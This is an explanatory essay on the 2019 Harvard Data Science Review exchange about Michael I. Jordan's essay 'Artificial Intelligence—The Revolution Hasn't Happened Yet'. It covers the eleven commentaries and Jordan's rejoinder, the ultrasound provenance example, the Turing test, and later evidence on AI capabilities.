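# The Harvard Data Science Review exchange on Michael I. Jordan's AI essay: the commentaries and his rejoinder

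## What Jordan's essay argued and who was invited to answer

In the summer of 2019, the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review* (HDSR) published Michael I. Jordan's essay "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", along with eleven commentaries by other researchers and Jordan's reply to them, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". Jordan and the commentators debated whether the work now called AI should aim to build a machine that thinks like a person or large systems of data, computers and people that operate safely.

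Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician born in 1956, taught at MIT for ten years and then at the University of California, Berkeley, where he is now professor emeritus. He also holds a chair on markets and machine learning in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for digital research. The BBVA Foundation credits him with a leading part in variational inference, a way of approximating calculations too large to do exactly, and with algorithms that spread machine learning over hundreds or thousands of computers.

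### From Medium to the journal

Jordan first published the essay on the blogging site Medium in the spring of 2018. On 15 May, Wright (2018) recommended it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. Maja Matarić, a roboticist who later wrote one of the commentaries, contributed to the post. Stephen José Hanson, a brain scientist at Rutgers, wrote a rebuttal whose title began "AI: Nope, the revolution is here". The two men debated three years later, and AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) has the transcript.

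HDSR suited the essay because its founding editor, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had promised a journal that would cut through the "hype and misinformation" around data science. He made the promise in the launch announcement, MIT News' *MIT Press and Harvard Data Science Initiative launch the Harvard Data Science Review*. The Harvard Department of Statistics dates the launch to 2 July 2019 in *Harvard Data Science Review Launches*. The journal accepted only solicited work for its first volume that year, according to its *Submissions* page.

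The commentaries formed an invited discussion, a format that statistics journals have long used. The editor picks people to respond to a paper, publishes their responses beside it, and lets the author reply to all of them in a rejoinder. The discussion ends with the rejoinder, so it includes no replies from commentators who Jordan says misread him.

Thirteen people wrote the eleven pieces. Candès, Duchi and Sabatti (2019) co-wrote *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, and Donoho (2019) gave his piece the same title.

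| Commentary by | Affiliation in 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks | MIT | Robotics |
| Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi, Chiara Sabatti | Stanford University | Statistics |
| Greg Crane | Tufts University | Classics, digital humanities |
| David Donoho | Stanford University | Statistics |
| Maria Fasli | University of Essex | Computer science |
| Barbara Grosz | Harvard University | Computer science |
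| Andrew Lo | MIT | Financial economics |
| Maja Matarić | University of Southern California | Robotics |
| Brendan McCord | Tulco Labs (in HDSR); US Department of Defense (in MIT News) | AI in industry and defence |
| Max Welling | University of Amsterdam and the chip maker Qualcomm | Machine learning |
| Rebecca Willett | University of Chicago | Statistics, computer science |

All the commentators except Fasli and Welling worked in the United States. Lo was the only economist, which matters because Jordan's rejoinder is largely about economics.

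### Four terms

Jordan first objects to the label "artificial intelligence." John McCarthy, then at Dartmouth College, coined the term in the 1950s for the hope of building software and hardware with human intelligence. Jordan calls this hope "human-imitative AI", meaning that the machine should seem human, at least mentally. It focused on the high-level human abilities of reasoning and thinking.

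McCarthy apparently wanted a new name partly to set his logic-based programme apart from that of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician behind "cybernetics", who drew on statistics, control theory and the study of signals. According to Jordan, it was Wiener's programme that prospered, under the name McCarthy had chosen.

Most of what people called AI in 2019 was machine learning, which uses algorithms and data to make predictions and help make decisions. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?*, a blog post from the month of the launch, gives shopping recommendations and fraud detection as typical examples, neither of which looks much like a mind. Jordan points out that companies such as Amazon were already using such methods to run their businesses around 2000, when hardly anyone called these methods AI.

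Jordan describes two aims besides human-imitative AI. Intelligence augmentation (IA) means using computation and data to extend what people can do. For example, a search engine extends memory, and a translation program extends the range of people one can talk to. Intelligent infrastructure (II) is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports human life at the scale of a society, such as a medical or transport system. *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) explains that II is hard because networks of devices must make vast numbers of decisions at nearly the same moment, together with many human decision-makers.

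Jordan applies these distinctions strictly. When Hanson, in the conversation that AIhub transcribed, brought up the protein-folding work of the AI company DeepMind, Jordan called it good science but would not call it AI. He saw it as optimization and biological knowledge, put together by good engineers.

### The ultrasound

The essay's main example comes from Jordan's life. Some fourteen years earlier, he and his pregnant wife went for an ultrasound. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus. She told them that these were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk had risen to 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would settle the question, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

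Jordan looked for the source of the numbers. About ten years earlier, a British team had established the spots, small deposits of calcium, as a predictor of Down syndrome. But the scanner in his wife's clinic had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the British one. He told the geneticist that the spots were probably false positives, visible only because the picture was sharper. She replied that this explained a rise in Down syndrome diagnoses a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and a healthy girl was born some months later.

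Jordan leaves the arithmetic to the reader. If the risk is 1 in 20, then among 3,000 pregnancies in the same position, 150 of the fetuses have Down syndrome. Testing all 3,000 women causes 10 losses, so the test finds 15 affected pregnancies for each loss it causes. If the spots are noise, the risk is whatever it was before the scan, a figure Jordan does not give. With an illustrative baseline of 1 in 1,000, only 3 of the 3,000 fetuses are affected, and the test still causes 10 losses, more than three for each case it finds.

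Whether the choice reverses depends on that baseline. *p* is the chance of Down syndrome, *q* the chance that the test ends the pregnancy, *V* the value that the parents place on knowing about an affected pregnancy, and *L* the weight they give to losing the fetus. On the simplest accounting they should test when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*, or equivalently *p*/*q* > *L*/*V*.

The left side of the second form, *p*/*q*, is 15 at a risk of 1 in 20 and 0.3 at a risk of 1 in 1,000. But a marker would have to multiply the risk fifty times to raise it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, and the medical literature reports a much smaller effect for these spots. *Segmental aneuploidies in fetuses with isolated echogenic intracardiac focus* (the last three words are the clinical name for such a spot) cites a 4.8-fold increase in relative risk in high-risk groups. Dividing 1 in 20 by 4.8 gives a baseline of about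 1 in 96, where *p*/*q* is still a little over 3. Parents who mind a loss twice as much as they value the diagnosis would still choose the test, but those who mind it five times as much would now refuse. So the story is sound as an illustration, but the complete reversal is one of several possible cases.

The other medical details are fairly accurate. *Foetal loss after chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis in twin pregnancies* cites a pooled miscarriage risk from amniocentesis of 0.35% in single pregnancies, close to 1 in 300. The share of fetuses with the spots ranges from 0.86% to 30% across the studies that *Segmental aneuploidies* collects, and varies partly with the ethnic make-up of the patients. Jones, Battaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound*, reviewed 19 papers from nine countries because the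 clinical meaning of the spots was still unclear. In the years after the Jordans' scan, a better test, which analyzes fetal DNA in the mother's blood, made the question largely moot. According to *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci*, the spots do not meaningfully change the risk once that test has shown it to be low.

The scale troubled Jordan. A back-of-the-envelope calculation convinced him that many thousands of people had received the same diagnosis that day, that many of them had gone on to amniocentesis, and that a number of babies had died needlessly. He does not print the calculation. The world had roughly 360,000 births a day at the time, so a marker with the frequencies above would turn up between 3,000 and 110,000 times a day if every pregnancy had a scan. But many pregnancies had no scan, and some clinics would not have quoted 1 in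 20, so "many thousands" is possible but a guess.

Jordan calls the failure one of provenance, a term from database research that covers where data arose, what inferences people drew from them, and how far those inferences apply to the case at hand. Nobody in the story did a bad job. The British researchers may well have been right about their own machine, the manufacturer built a sharper one, and the geneticist passed on a published figure. But the figure was passed on without its condition, that it held for scans of a certain resolution. The clinic had noticed the rise in diagnoses but hadn't connected it to the new equipment. A more careful doctor would have helped one couple, as a statistician in the family did here. Protecting everyone else takes a medical system that keeps a record of where each number came from and checks whether it still applies. Building that system is a problem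 of intelligent infrastructure and doesn't require an artificial doctor.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Jordan argues that success in human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the problems of intelligence augmentation (IA) and intelligent infrastructure (II). Even if human-imitative AI succeeded, better medicine and transport would not necessarily follow.

His case against sufficiency is the self-driving car. Suppose that engineers copy a good human driver perfectly and put the copy in every vehicle. The roads would then hold the same loose collection of cars as before, each looking mostly ahead and ignorant of where the others are going, only less distracted. Jordan expects a working transport system to look more like air traffic control, and to be far more complex than today's version of it, because it would draw on masses of data to make fine-grained decisions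 about very many vehicles. Copying the driver supplies none of that coordination. (Driverless taxis have since carried passengers through ordinary traffic with no such system around them, so the example works better for transport as a whole than for the single car.)

Jordan uses historical examples to argue that imitating human intelligence isn't necessary for solving other problems. Civil engineers did not begin by trying to create an artificial bricklayer, and chemical engineers did not first build an artificial chemist to work out how to build a factory. He made the same point to Hanson in 2021, in response to a remark he had read and attributed to DeepMind's chief executive, that one should solve intelligence first and then use it to solve the other problems.

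The history shows that an engineering field can develop without an artificial practitioner. It is weaker evidence against the people Jordan is answering, who believe that a machine with human-level intelligence would be the best means of solving everything else. Their claim is about what such a machine could do if it existed, and past chemical engineers never had an artificial chemist to try. In the essay, Jordan mostly replies that the machine was science fiction, while the problems of IA and II had already arrived. This part of his case therefore depends on his estimate of how far off human-imitative AI was, which several commentators also discussed.

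He adds that II poses problems that researchers in human-imitative AI do not treat as central. Its stores of knowledge sit in many places, change quickly and contradict one another. It has plenty of data on a few people and very little on most. Hospitals or companies that compete, or that answer to different authorities, must find ways to share what they know. II also needs incentives and prices, a point Jordan expands in the rejoinder.

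### A human-centric engineering discipline

Jordan wants a new branch of engineering. People put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and some of them collapsed. In his view, people are now building systems that draw inferences and make decisions for whole societies in a similar way, with good components but no settled principles for combining them. Older branches of engineering were based on physics and chemistry, while this one would be based on ideas that the twentieth century made precise, including information, algorithms, uncertainty and optimization. Because so much of its data comes from and concerns people, it would also need the social sciences and the humanities, which is why Jordan calls it "human-centric". Wright highlighted the role of institutions in the proposal. Jordan expected industry to keep driving the technology, but he thought universities were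 essential as the place where these disciplines can work together.

Jordan does not claim that science has to come first, and he told Hanson that chemical engineers often built things and learned by doing, and sometimes failed. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, Grosz (2019) says the call for this discipline is the most important thing in the essay, then discusses what she thinks he left out.

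### How far AI had got, in Jordan's view

Jordan wrote that human-imitative AI had seen limited success, despite what newspapers suggested, and was still very far from its aspirations. He acknowledged the well-known advances in computer vision, speech recognition, game-playing and robotics. Services that augment human intelligence could conceivably involve high-level reasoning or thought, he wrote, but at the time they did not. They mostly matched strings and performed numerical operations, which captured patterns that people could use.

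He also listed problems that he considered unsolved: bringing meaning and reasoning into programs that handle language, getting machines to infer and represent causes, representing uncertainty in a form that computers can handle efficiently, and developing systems that set and pursue long-term goals. A profile of Jordan in The Institute (2021), written for members of the engineering society IEEE, repeats the last point and adds that AI systems did not form the kinds of semantic representations that humans do.

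Those statements describe the technology as it stood. Jordan also made one forecast in the essay, without giving a date, that computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future."

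## Whether imitating human intelligence is the right goal, and how near it was

Most of the commentators accepted Jordan's account of human-imitative AI, and he counted only McCord and Lo as opposed to it. He made two separate claims, that machines were far from human-level intelligence and that reaching it should not be the field's main goal. Events since 2019 count against the first claim but have much less bearing on the second.

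### Recycled intelligence

In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Donoho, one of the sceptics, observes that people had learned to record their own actions on a task, and that computers could recycle those records into new decisions. He called this "recycled intelligence". The recycled decisions score as well as human ones, or perhaps better, since a computer doesn't tire or act on impulse.

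The phrase describes supervised learning, which Jordan calls the workhorse of modern machine learning. *The New Associationism* (2026) defines it by its training data, which consist of pairs of an input and a label. An engineer collects *n* such pairs and searches for a function *f* that makes the average error

(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

as small as possible. Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is its recorded label, and the loss is a number that grows with the gap between *f*'s answer and the label. If the inputs are photographs and the labels are names that people gave them, *f* comes to name new photographs roughly as those people would. The labels need not come from a human annotator, as *The New Associationism* points out. For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word, which the writer has already supplied. So Donoho's phrase also fits the first stage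 of training for the chatbots that arrived after he wrote.

The formula uses the recorded answers but no information about whether they were right. If the people who made the labels shared a mistake, more data only makes *f* better at reproducing it. Donoho warned that recycled intelligence "may give systematically wrong answers". His example is the spellchecker, which he says is as likely to create a memorable error in an excellent and careful speller's text as to improve it. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker catches every misspelling but wrongly changes one good word in 5,000, perhaps a rare surname. It would greatly help a writer who misspells one word in 50, but a writer who misspells one in 5,000 would gain nothing, because the checker would add about as many errors as it removed.

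Conversable Economist also uses the phrase for Jordan's ultrasound story, which stretches its meaning. The geneticist applied an old finding to scans from a new machine, but no program had learned from anyone's recorded decisions.

Jordan called the phrase "spot-on" but did not address Donoho's harder point in the same passage, that recycled intelligence should not be called augmented intelligence because it adds nothing to the range of things humans can do. This conflicts with one of Jordan's own examples. He counted translation programs as intelligence augmentation, and they learn from translations that people have already made. Who is right depends on whether the range is that of humanity or of an individual. Humanity could already translate Finnish into Korean, but most individuals could not, so the program gives them a new ability. Jordan's usage is more practical for an engineer deciding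 what to build, though Donoho's is a fair warning to anyone who expects such a program to discover something.

### AlphaGo and what was still missing

Jordan objected that recycling could not explain all the recent excitement. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used reinforcement learning. A program of this kind tries moves in a simulator, receives a reward if it wins, and adjusts itself to make the choices that led to rewards more likely. It does this without a recorded right answer for each position. Jordan suggested calling this "trial-and-error-with-simulator intelligence".

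AlphaGo is a less pure example than he implied. The 2016 version first learned from the games of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, didn't use human games, so it fits his description better.

Hanson gave Jordan an older example in their debate, which AIhub transcribed. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had trained a backgammon program on examples of his own play, and Hanson asked him what would happen when a better player came along. Tesauro later had two networks learn by trial and error, playing each other for about a month. He then wrote to Hanson that the program was beating him and that he didn't know how. Jordan told Hanson that DeepMind's game-playing was a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath, in which the company had run existing algorithms on massive hardware. A game also has exact rules, so a program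 can lose a million times with almost no harm, whereas nobody has a comparable simulator for a hospital.

Brooks's commentary, *Challenges for human-level intelligence* (2019), discussed what recycling and trial and error both lack. Jordan shared Brooks's puzzlement that so many sellers of AI thought they were close to the goal of McCarthy and Turing. The year before, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks had listed seven capabilities that the AI of the day could hardly manage, including real perception, skilled handling of objects, reading a book, and writing or debugging a program. The next part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, proposed four goals based on what children can do, such as matching the dexterity of a six-year-old. Brooks wrote in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that in surveys of experts, he usually expected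 human-level AI to take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person did.

Fasli gave a shorter list of missing abilities. People have flaws, she wrote, but they decide well, cope with uncertainty, and can "apply learnings from one problem to a completely different domain". Jordan quoted her partly to make clear that he did not oppose research on human-imitative AI, which he called a grand and worthy enterprise.

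Candès and two fellow statisticians worried that a machine that succeeded in imitating people would inherit their limits, which are unreasonable in many applications. Jordan agreed, and pointed out how useful it had been for technology to use light that human eyes can't see. The three statisticians also preferred to call the whole field "data science", a plainer name. Jordan cited this with approval, and the name has the advantage of not implying anything about minds.

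Jordan added his own complaint about error bars, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. He jokingly offered the theory that West Coast researchers agree with him and East Coast researchers don't, which fitted the commentaries he had discussed so far. A system that tests a million such theories, all false, at the usual 5% threshold will "confirm" about 50,000 of them. Jordan thought most AI systems of the time handled this problem badly and also lacked the common sense to drop a silly theory before testing it.

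### The case for imitating people

McCord asked what should guide researchers if not the brain, and found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be". A good argument for this view is that the brain proves physical matter can reason, plan and learn a new trade, so a researcher who tries to copy it knows that the goal is reachable. Jordan answered with a thought experiment about Martians who find a second kind of intelligence in how a city gets its food. He also stressed how little anyone understood about the way neurons produce thought. In 2021 he told Hanson that a Newtonian sort of understanding might take decades or centuries.

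The language models that followed fit neither man's picture very well. Engineers built them without a theory of the brain and train them by backpropagation, which works out how to change each of a network's internal weights to reduce its error. Jordan told Hanson that control theorists had the same mathematics in the 1960s and no interest in brains. He added that David Rumelhart, the psychologist who reinvented it, was somewhat embarrassed that it sent signals backwards, which the brain doesn't do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whom *The New Associationism* quotes, said that supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples, does not happen in nature either. But the models learned from an enormous record of what people had written, so McCord was right to look to human intelligence, although the engineers copied its output rather than its mechanism.

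McCord also said Jordan contradicted himself by denying that a revolution had happened while describing revolutionary changes. Jordan replied that easy data collection, computing as a utility, and effective methods of analysis, all at massive scale, were indeed revolutionary new forces. He said they had created new problems, and a revolution would mean solving them. Calling it an "AI revolution" would be a further claim, and he referred readers who were still unconvinced to Donoho. The reply is consistent, but few people would guess from reading the essay's title that it refers to unsolved engineering problems.

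Hanson disagreed with Jordan on different grounds. The full title of his rebuttal to the Medium essay ended "and this time it is the real thing", and his best evidence in the debate was translation. At a machine learning conference, in 2017 as he remembered it, he had met a Google Brain team whose system translated phenomenally well. When he asked how they dealt with syntax, they said they didn't know much about it and weren't really working with a linguist. Hanson found their ignorance frightening, but he could not dismiss the results. Jordan said he didn't think such work would be very successful in the real world. "But it has!" Hanson answered, and people were using it.

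Hanson did not expect size alone to produce intelligence, though. He predicted that nobody would find a "70 trillion weight thing" that suddenly became intelligent, and that the approach would eventually collapse, perhaps leading to a third backlash against neural networks. By the end, the two men differed mostly in which problems interested them. Hanson wanted to know why networks with far too many parameters worked at all. Jordan said this did not interest him, although he was glad others were studying it. He wanted to know how to place such systems in a society where people have competing interests, and how to get the systems to grasp meaning when all they did was mimic humans.

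### The Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jordan asked his colleagues to retire the test. He granted that it had been useful in philosophy and history, but said that it "incentivizes fakery" and is a poor measure of progress in engineering. He also predicted that some sellers of AI would soon boast of passing it after collecting more data and running more trial-and-error searches. Brooks had also played down the test in his 2018 series of essays, the second of which is titled *Beyond the Turing Test*, treating it as a rhetorical device.

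In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported the result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They had students and paid online participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then pick the human. Some of the programs were prompted to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, while others got only basic instructions. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple script from the 1960s.

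| Program | Told to play a character? | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would take the program for the human half the time. Judges took GPT-4.5 with its character for the human much more often than that, and so more often than they chose the actual human. This shows that a machine can pass a five-minute version of the test.

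The table also supports Jordan's objection. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities in both conditions, but its score doubled when it was given a role to play. GPT-4o could write code and summarize a legal contract, yet it scored no better than a script from the 1960s, so the measure is of little use to an engineer.

### What machines have done since

Performance on work tasks is better evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for the public models of late 2026, which were tested on new and harder tasks. The time horizon doubled nearly five times in those 20 months,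 and METR finds that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points, among *n* points on a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n* to a power that shrinks towards 1. The model's proof showed that it can grow faster than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

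On this evidence, Jordan's estimate of how far AI was from imitating human intelligence was wrong, including his forecast about abstract reasoning. Seven years later, models can complete, about half the time, software projects that would take a skilled person more than three working days. People still set the goals, METR's tasks are mostly software with answers that a computer can check, and a 50% success rate is too low for a clinic. Even with these limits, the models are far more capable than the string-matching programs Jordan described.

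Donoho's claim that recycled intelligence cannot extend the range of human abilities now needs a narrower reading, because no mathematician had recorded a disproof of Erdős's conjecture for a model to recycle. His claim may still hold for a system that only imitates its examples. But developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning, so the same system combines the two kinds of intelligence that Jordan distinguished. AI systems can now write and debug programs, which was one of Brooks's items. This evidence doesn't show that they can do what his items about hands and perception describe, since neither METR's tasks nor a geometry proof requires picking anything up. Fasli was right about people, but transfer between domains no longer distinguishes them as clearly from machines, now that one model can translate a letter, fix a program and work on a proof.

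Jordan called it "unrealistic and distracting" to make putting thought into computers the main aim of information technology and to expect thinking computers to solve our problems. "Unrealistic" now looks wrong, but no benchmark can refute "distracting", because it is a judgement about priorities. For example, a model's ability to prove theorems does not by itself help a clinic discover that its risk figures came from an older scanner.

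Jordan's opponents have still gained some ground here. In 2021 he called the plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems "so wrong on so many levels". OpenAI has since built some sort of general reasoner and then used it to solve an open problem in geometry, which is the order he had mocked. Mathematics is the easiest case for that plan, because a proof doesn't require rival institutions, such as hospitals, to cooperate. In 2019 Jordan could treat the plan as science fiction, but whether it would also work in medicine or transport is now a serious question.

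### What Jordan and Brooks say now

Jordan has not moved towards the AI companies' view. In a May 2026 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, he argues that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is mostly a public relations term. According to the programme's summary, he wants people to see AI as an economy with many participants, rather than the contest to build a "disembodied superintelligence" that the companies see, and he wants it to improve people, not replace them. He objects to superintelligence as a framing for the work, and the summary includes no prediction from him about whether it will arrive by a given date.

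Jordan also still makes his complaint about error bars. He raises it against AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, and offers a remedy called prediction-powered inference. A scientist makes an estimate from a model's predictions for many cases, measures the prediction errors in a smaller set where the truth is known, and uses those errors to correct the estimate and calculate its uncertainty. The method is a good example of what Jordan wants from the field, because it makes an imperfect model safe to use without making the model smarter.

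Brooks also remains a sceptic, with concessions. In 2025, in *AI: great expectations*, he republished with a commentary Brooks (1988), a magazine column in which he had doubted that intelligence has any single key. He called generative AI and humanoid robots the "current two maelstroms of hype", but agreed that programming had become one of the more consistently successful uses of large language models. In 1962 Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor who planned a machine with 1,500 adjustable weights, had predicted that people would soon converse with neural networks instead of programming. Brooks mocked that prediction in 1988. He now thinks that Widrow had the direction right and the scale wrong by a factor of more than a billion, and he notes that today's models still don't keep learning as Widrow's machine was supposed to.

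In the same commentary Brooks cites Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He could be making the second mistake in his own forecasts for human-level AI.

Donoho has also criticized his own profession. At a 2024 meeting recorded in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), he praised a speaker from another field for listing the things statisticians were "in denial" about.

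### Catastrophic risk

The 2019 texts contain very little about AI as a danger to humanity. In his essay, Jordan sets aside nightmares of superhuman machines to discuss the technology already in people's lives. In the rejoinder, he grants that "far-out science fiction" helps people think about long-term consequences, then asks everyone to return to the current century. Neither text examines how people might lose control of an AI system. Of the passages Jordan quotes from the commentaries, the closest to this subject is Lo's remark that modern AI is too powerful to entrust to *Homo sapiens*, but that is a concern about the people using AI.

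The harms Jordan does discuss are serious. Babies die because a statistic is used outside its original context, and drivers jam a road because an app sent them all the same way. A badly designed system that many people rely on can cause such failures without being intelligent. Jordan still sees safety as a property of the whole system, as he told Machine Learning Street Talk. That principle could cover a highly capable AI as well as a medical scanner. But in 2019 he left out highly capable AI because he thought it was far away, and that reason is now much weaker.

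## What people and institutions add to the engineering problem

If safety is a property of the whole system, engineers have to think about the people who use it and the companies that sell it. Six of the commentators wrote about these people and companies, or about what the technology is for. Jordan agreed with most of what they said and argued at length only with Lo.

### Grosz and the AI-versus-HCI wars

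Grosz praised the essay but thought it lacked two things that should inform Jordan's new discipline. In her abstract, she describes them as "an important historical lesson" and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenges.

Jordan's reply suggests that the history was the old dispute between AI and human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems around them. In the best-known round, in 1997, Pattie Maes of MIT argued for software agents that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted users to stay in charge, with controls they could see and actions they could undo. Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* traces the split back to Aristotle's trust in logic and Leonardo da Vinci's trust in observation. The comparison fits McCarthy's logic-based programme better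 than machine learning, which relies on empirical data, though its researchers do not always study users empirically.

The engineering problem very probably includes the people who have to work with the system. Grosz makes that case in her Berkman Klein Center talk, *Designing AI to Complement Humanity*. Like Jordan, she sees little point in copying human intelligence, which is limited and which people already produce by having children. But almost anything engineers build will operate among people, and she wants designers to plan for that from the beginning instead of building the machine first and assuming people will adjust.

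Grosz's example is the semi-autonomous car, which drives itself for a while and then hands control back to the driver. A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, understand the road and take the wheel. At 110 kilometres an hour the car covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, so engineers must know how long people take to respond, which they can't learn from the car's sensors. She adds that engineers must also understand how people behave around fully autonomous cars, because these still meet pedestrians and cyclists. This complicates Jordan's comparison with air traffic control, which doesn't have to account for pedestrians.

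Jordan replied that he didn't know which camp he belonged to. He said neither had shown much interest in statistics, optimization and the other fields he came from, although most of the recent progress built on those fields. He cared more about connecting computation to the external world than about using it to explore "a putative internal world", so he would reluctantly accept the label "HCI".

That makes Jordan's position clear, but Grosz had asked what the discipline should contain. His essay partly covers her point by calling for a "human-centric" discipline that includes the social sciences, but it explains the ultrasound case only by the missing record of where the risk figure came from. Even if the clinic had kept such a record, someone would still have to decide whether the warning appears on the geneticist's screen, whether it interrupts her, and how she explains it to a frightened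 couple. These are HCI questions, and a bad answer to any of them could lead to the same unnecessary amniocentesis.

Parts of the AI field had already moved toward Grosz's view. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018) describes a long-running Stanford study with which Grosz is affiliated. The study's report found the field shifting toward systems that can "collaborate effectively with people".

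HDSR itself returned to the subject seven years after the exchange. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons from past accidents and ask engineers to treat social and organizational dynamics as first-order concerns, on a level with the algorithm. The AUC (area under the curve) is a common score for programs that sort cases into two groups. It equals the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score, *s*₊, than a randomly chosen negative case, *s*₋:

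AUC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋)

A variation on the ultrasound story shows how a clinic's false alarms can increase without changing the AUC. Suppose a program scores each fetus for risk, and a sharper scanner adds the same amount *c* to every score. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUC. But the clinic flags every score above a fixed threshold *t*, so the share of healthy pregnancies it flags rises from P(*s*₋ > *t*) to P(*s*₋ > *t* − *c*). If the healthy scores originally follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *t* is 2 and *c* is 1, that share rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. An engineer who checks only the AUC would miss this roughly sevenfold increase in false alarms.

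The staff in Jordan's story noticed the rise, but apparently it was nobody's job to ask the manufacturer about it. Kroll and colleagues call for organizations to make responsibilities traceable, which would extend Jordan's idea of provenance from numbers to the people responsible for them.

Grosz also wants ethicists, psychologists and social scientists to take part before a system is released. Repairs afterwards don't always work, and Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* reports that computer scientists learned this sooner than others. Harvard responded by having philosophers teach ethics in many of its computer science classes. Grosz warns that people from different fields need years to develop a common vocabulary, and that nobody can shorten the process.

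### Lo and artificial stupidity

Lo wanted engineers to study people because people make predictable mistakes. He proposed modelling human failings in software so that algorithms and interfaces could correct for them. He pointed out that human instincts developed in surroundings very different from a modern economy.

Lo calls the idea "artificial stupidity." In *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity*, an article for the finance magazine Risk.net, he says that smarter algorithms can't yet stop people from making bad investment decisions. A robo-adviser is a program that chooses and adjusts a client's investments. The idea grew out of Lo's work on markets. According to *Bloomberg: artificial stupidity*, Finadium's summary of one of his talks, he thinks the standard theory that prices already reflect the available information is incomplete.

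Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into shares. Prices fall by 30%, and the investor panics, sells for $70,000, and buys back when prices have recovered to 84% of their starting level. Once prices return to that starting level, the investor has about $83,000. An investor who kept half the money in cash would have lost only 15% in the fall, might have held on, and would then be back at $100,000. A program that models only the market would probably recommend all shares, because their expected return is higher. To recommend the mixture, it would also need to model how this investor reacts to losses.

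Jordan had hoped that an economist would respond to his brief mention of microeconomics, and he called Lo's proposal perfectly reasonable. But he said it was just intelligence augmentation under another description, and that one might call it "stupidity mitigation". He is right by his own broad definition, since Lo's program would help people do something they do badly alone.

People see patterns in noise and confuse correlation with causation, especially in large modern datasets. Jordan's substantive objection was that modelling this weakness might not be the best way to avoid it. His argument is better for a question such as whether white spots predict Down syndrome, because a sound statistical procedure gives the right answer without any theory of why geneticists err. Lo's approach is stronger where a fallible person has to make the decision, because an investor's panic still matters under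 any procedure that leaves the investor free to sell.

Lo and Jordan also disagreed about the history of AI. Lo described a once unified field that was splitting apart because of its success, and he hoped it would reunite. In Jordan's version, machine learning, with help from statistics and optimization, began to produce impressive results on human-imitative tasks, and someone started calling the work AI because it sounded better. He guessed that this was the public relations department of a Californian IT company. Academic AI researchers who had paid little attention to machine learning then found their field back in the news, which pleased some and made others uncomfortable. Apart from the guess about public relations, Jordan's account fits the early split between McCarthy and Wiener better than Lo's does.

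Lo also wrote that data science, "under the mantle of AI", had become a worthy competitor to statistics. Jordan knew of no data scientist who saw it that way. He sees data science as a broad field in which statisticians work with researchers in databases and distributed systems. Lo's remark makes more sense as a description of university departments, which do compete for students and money.

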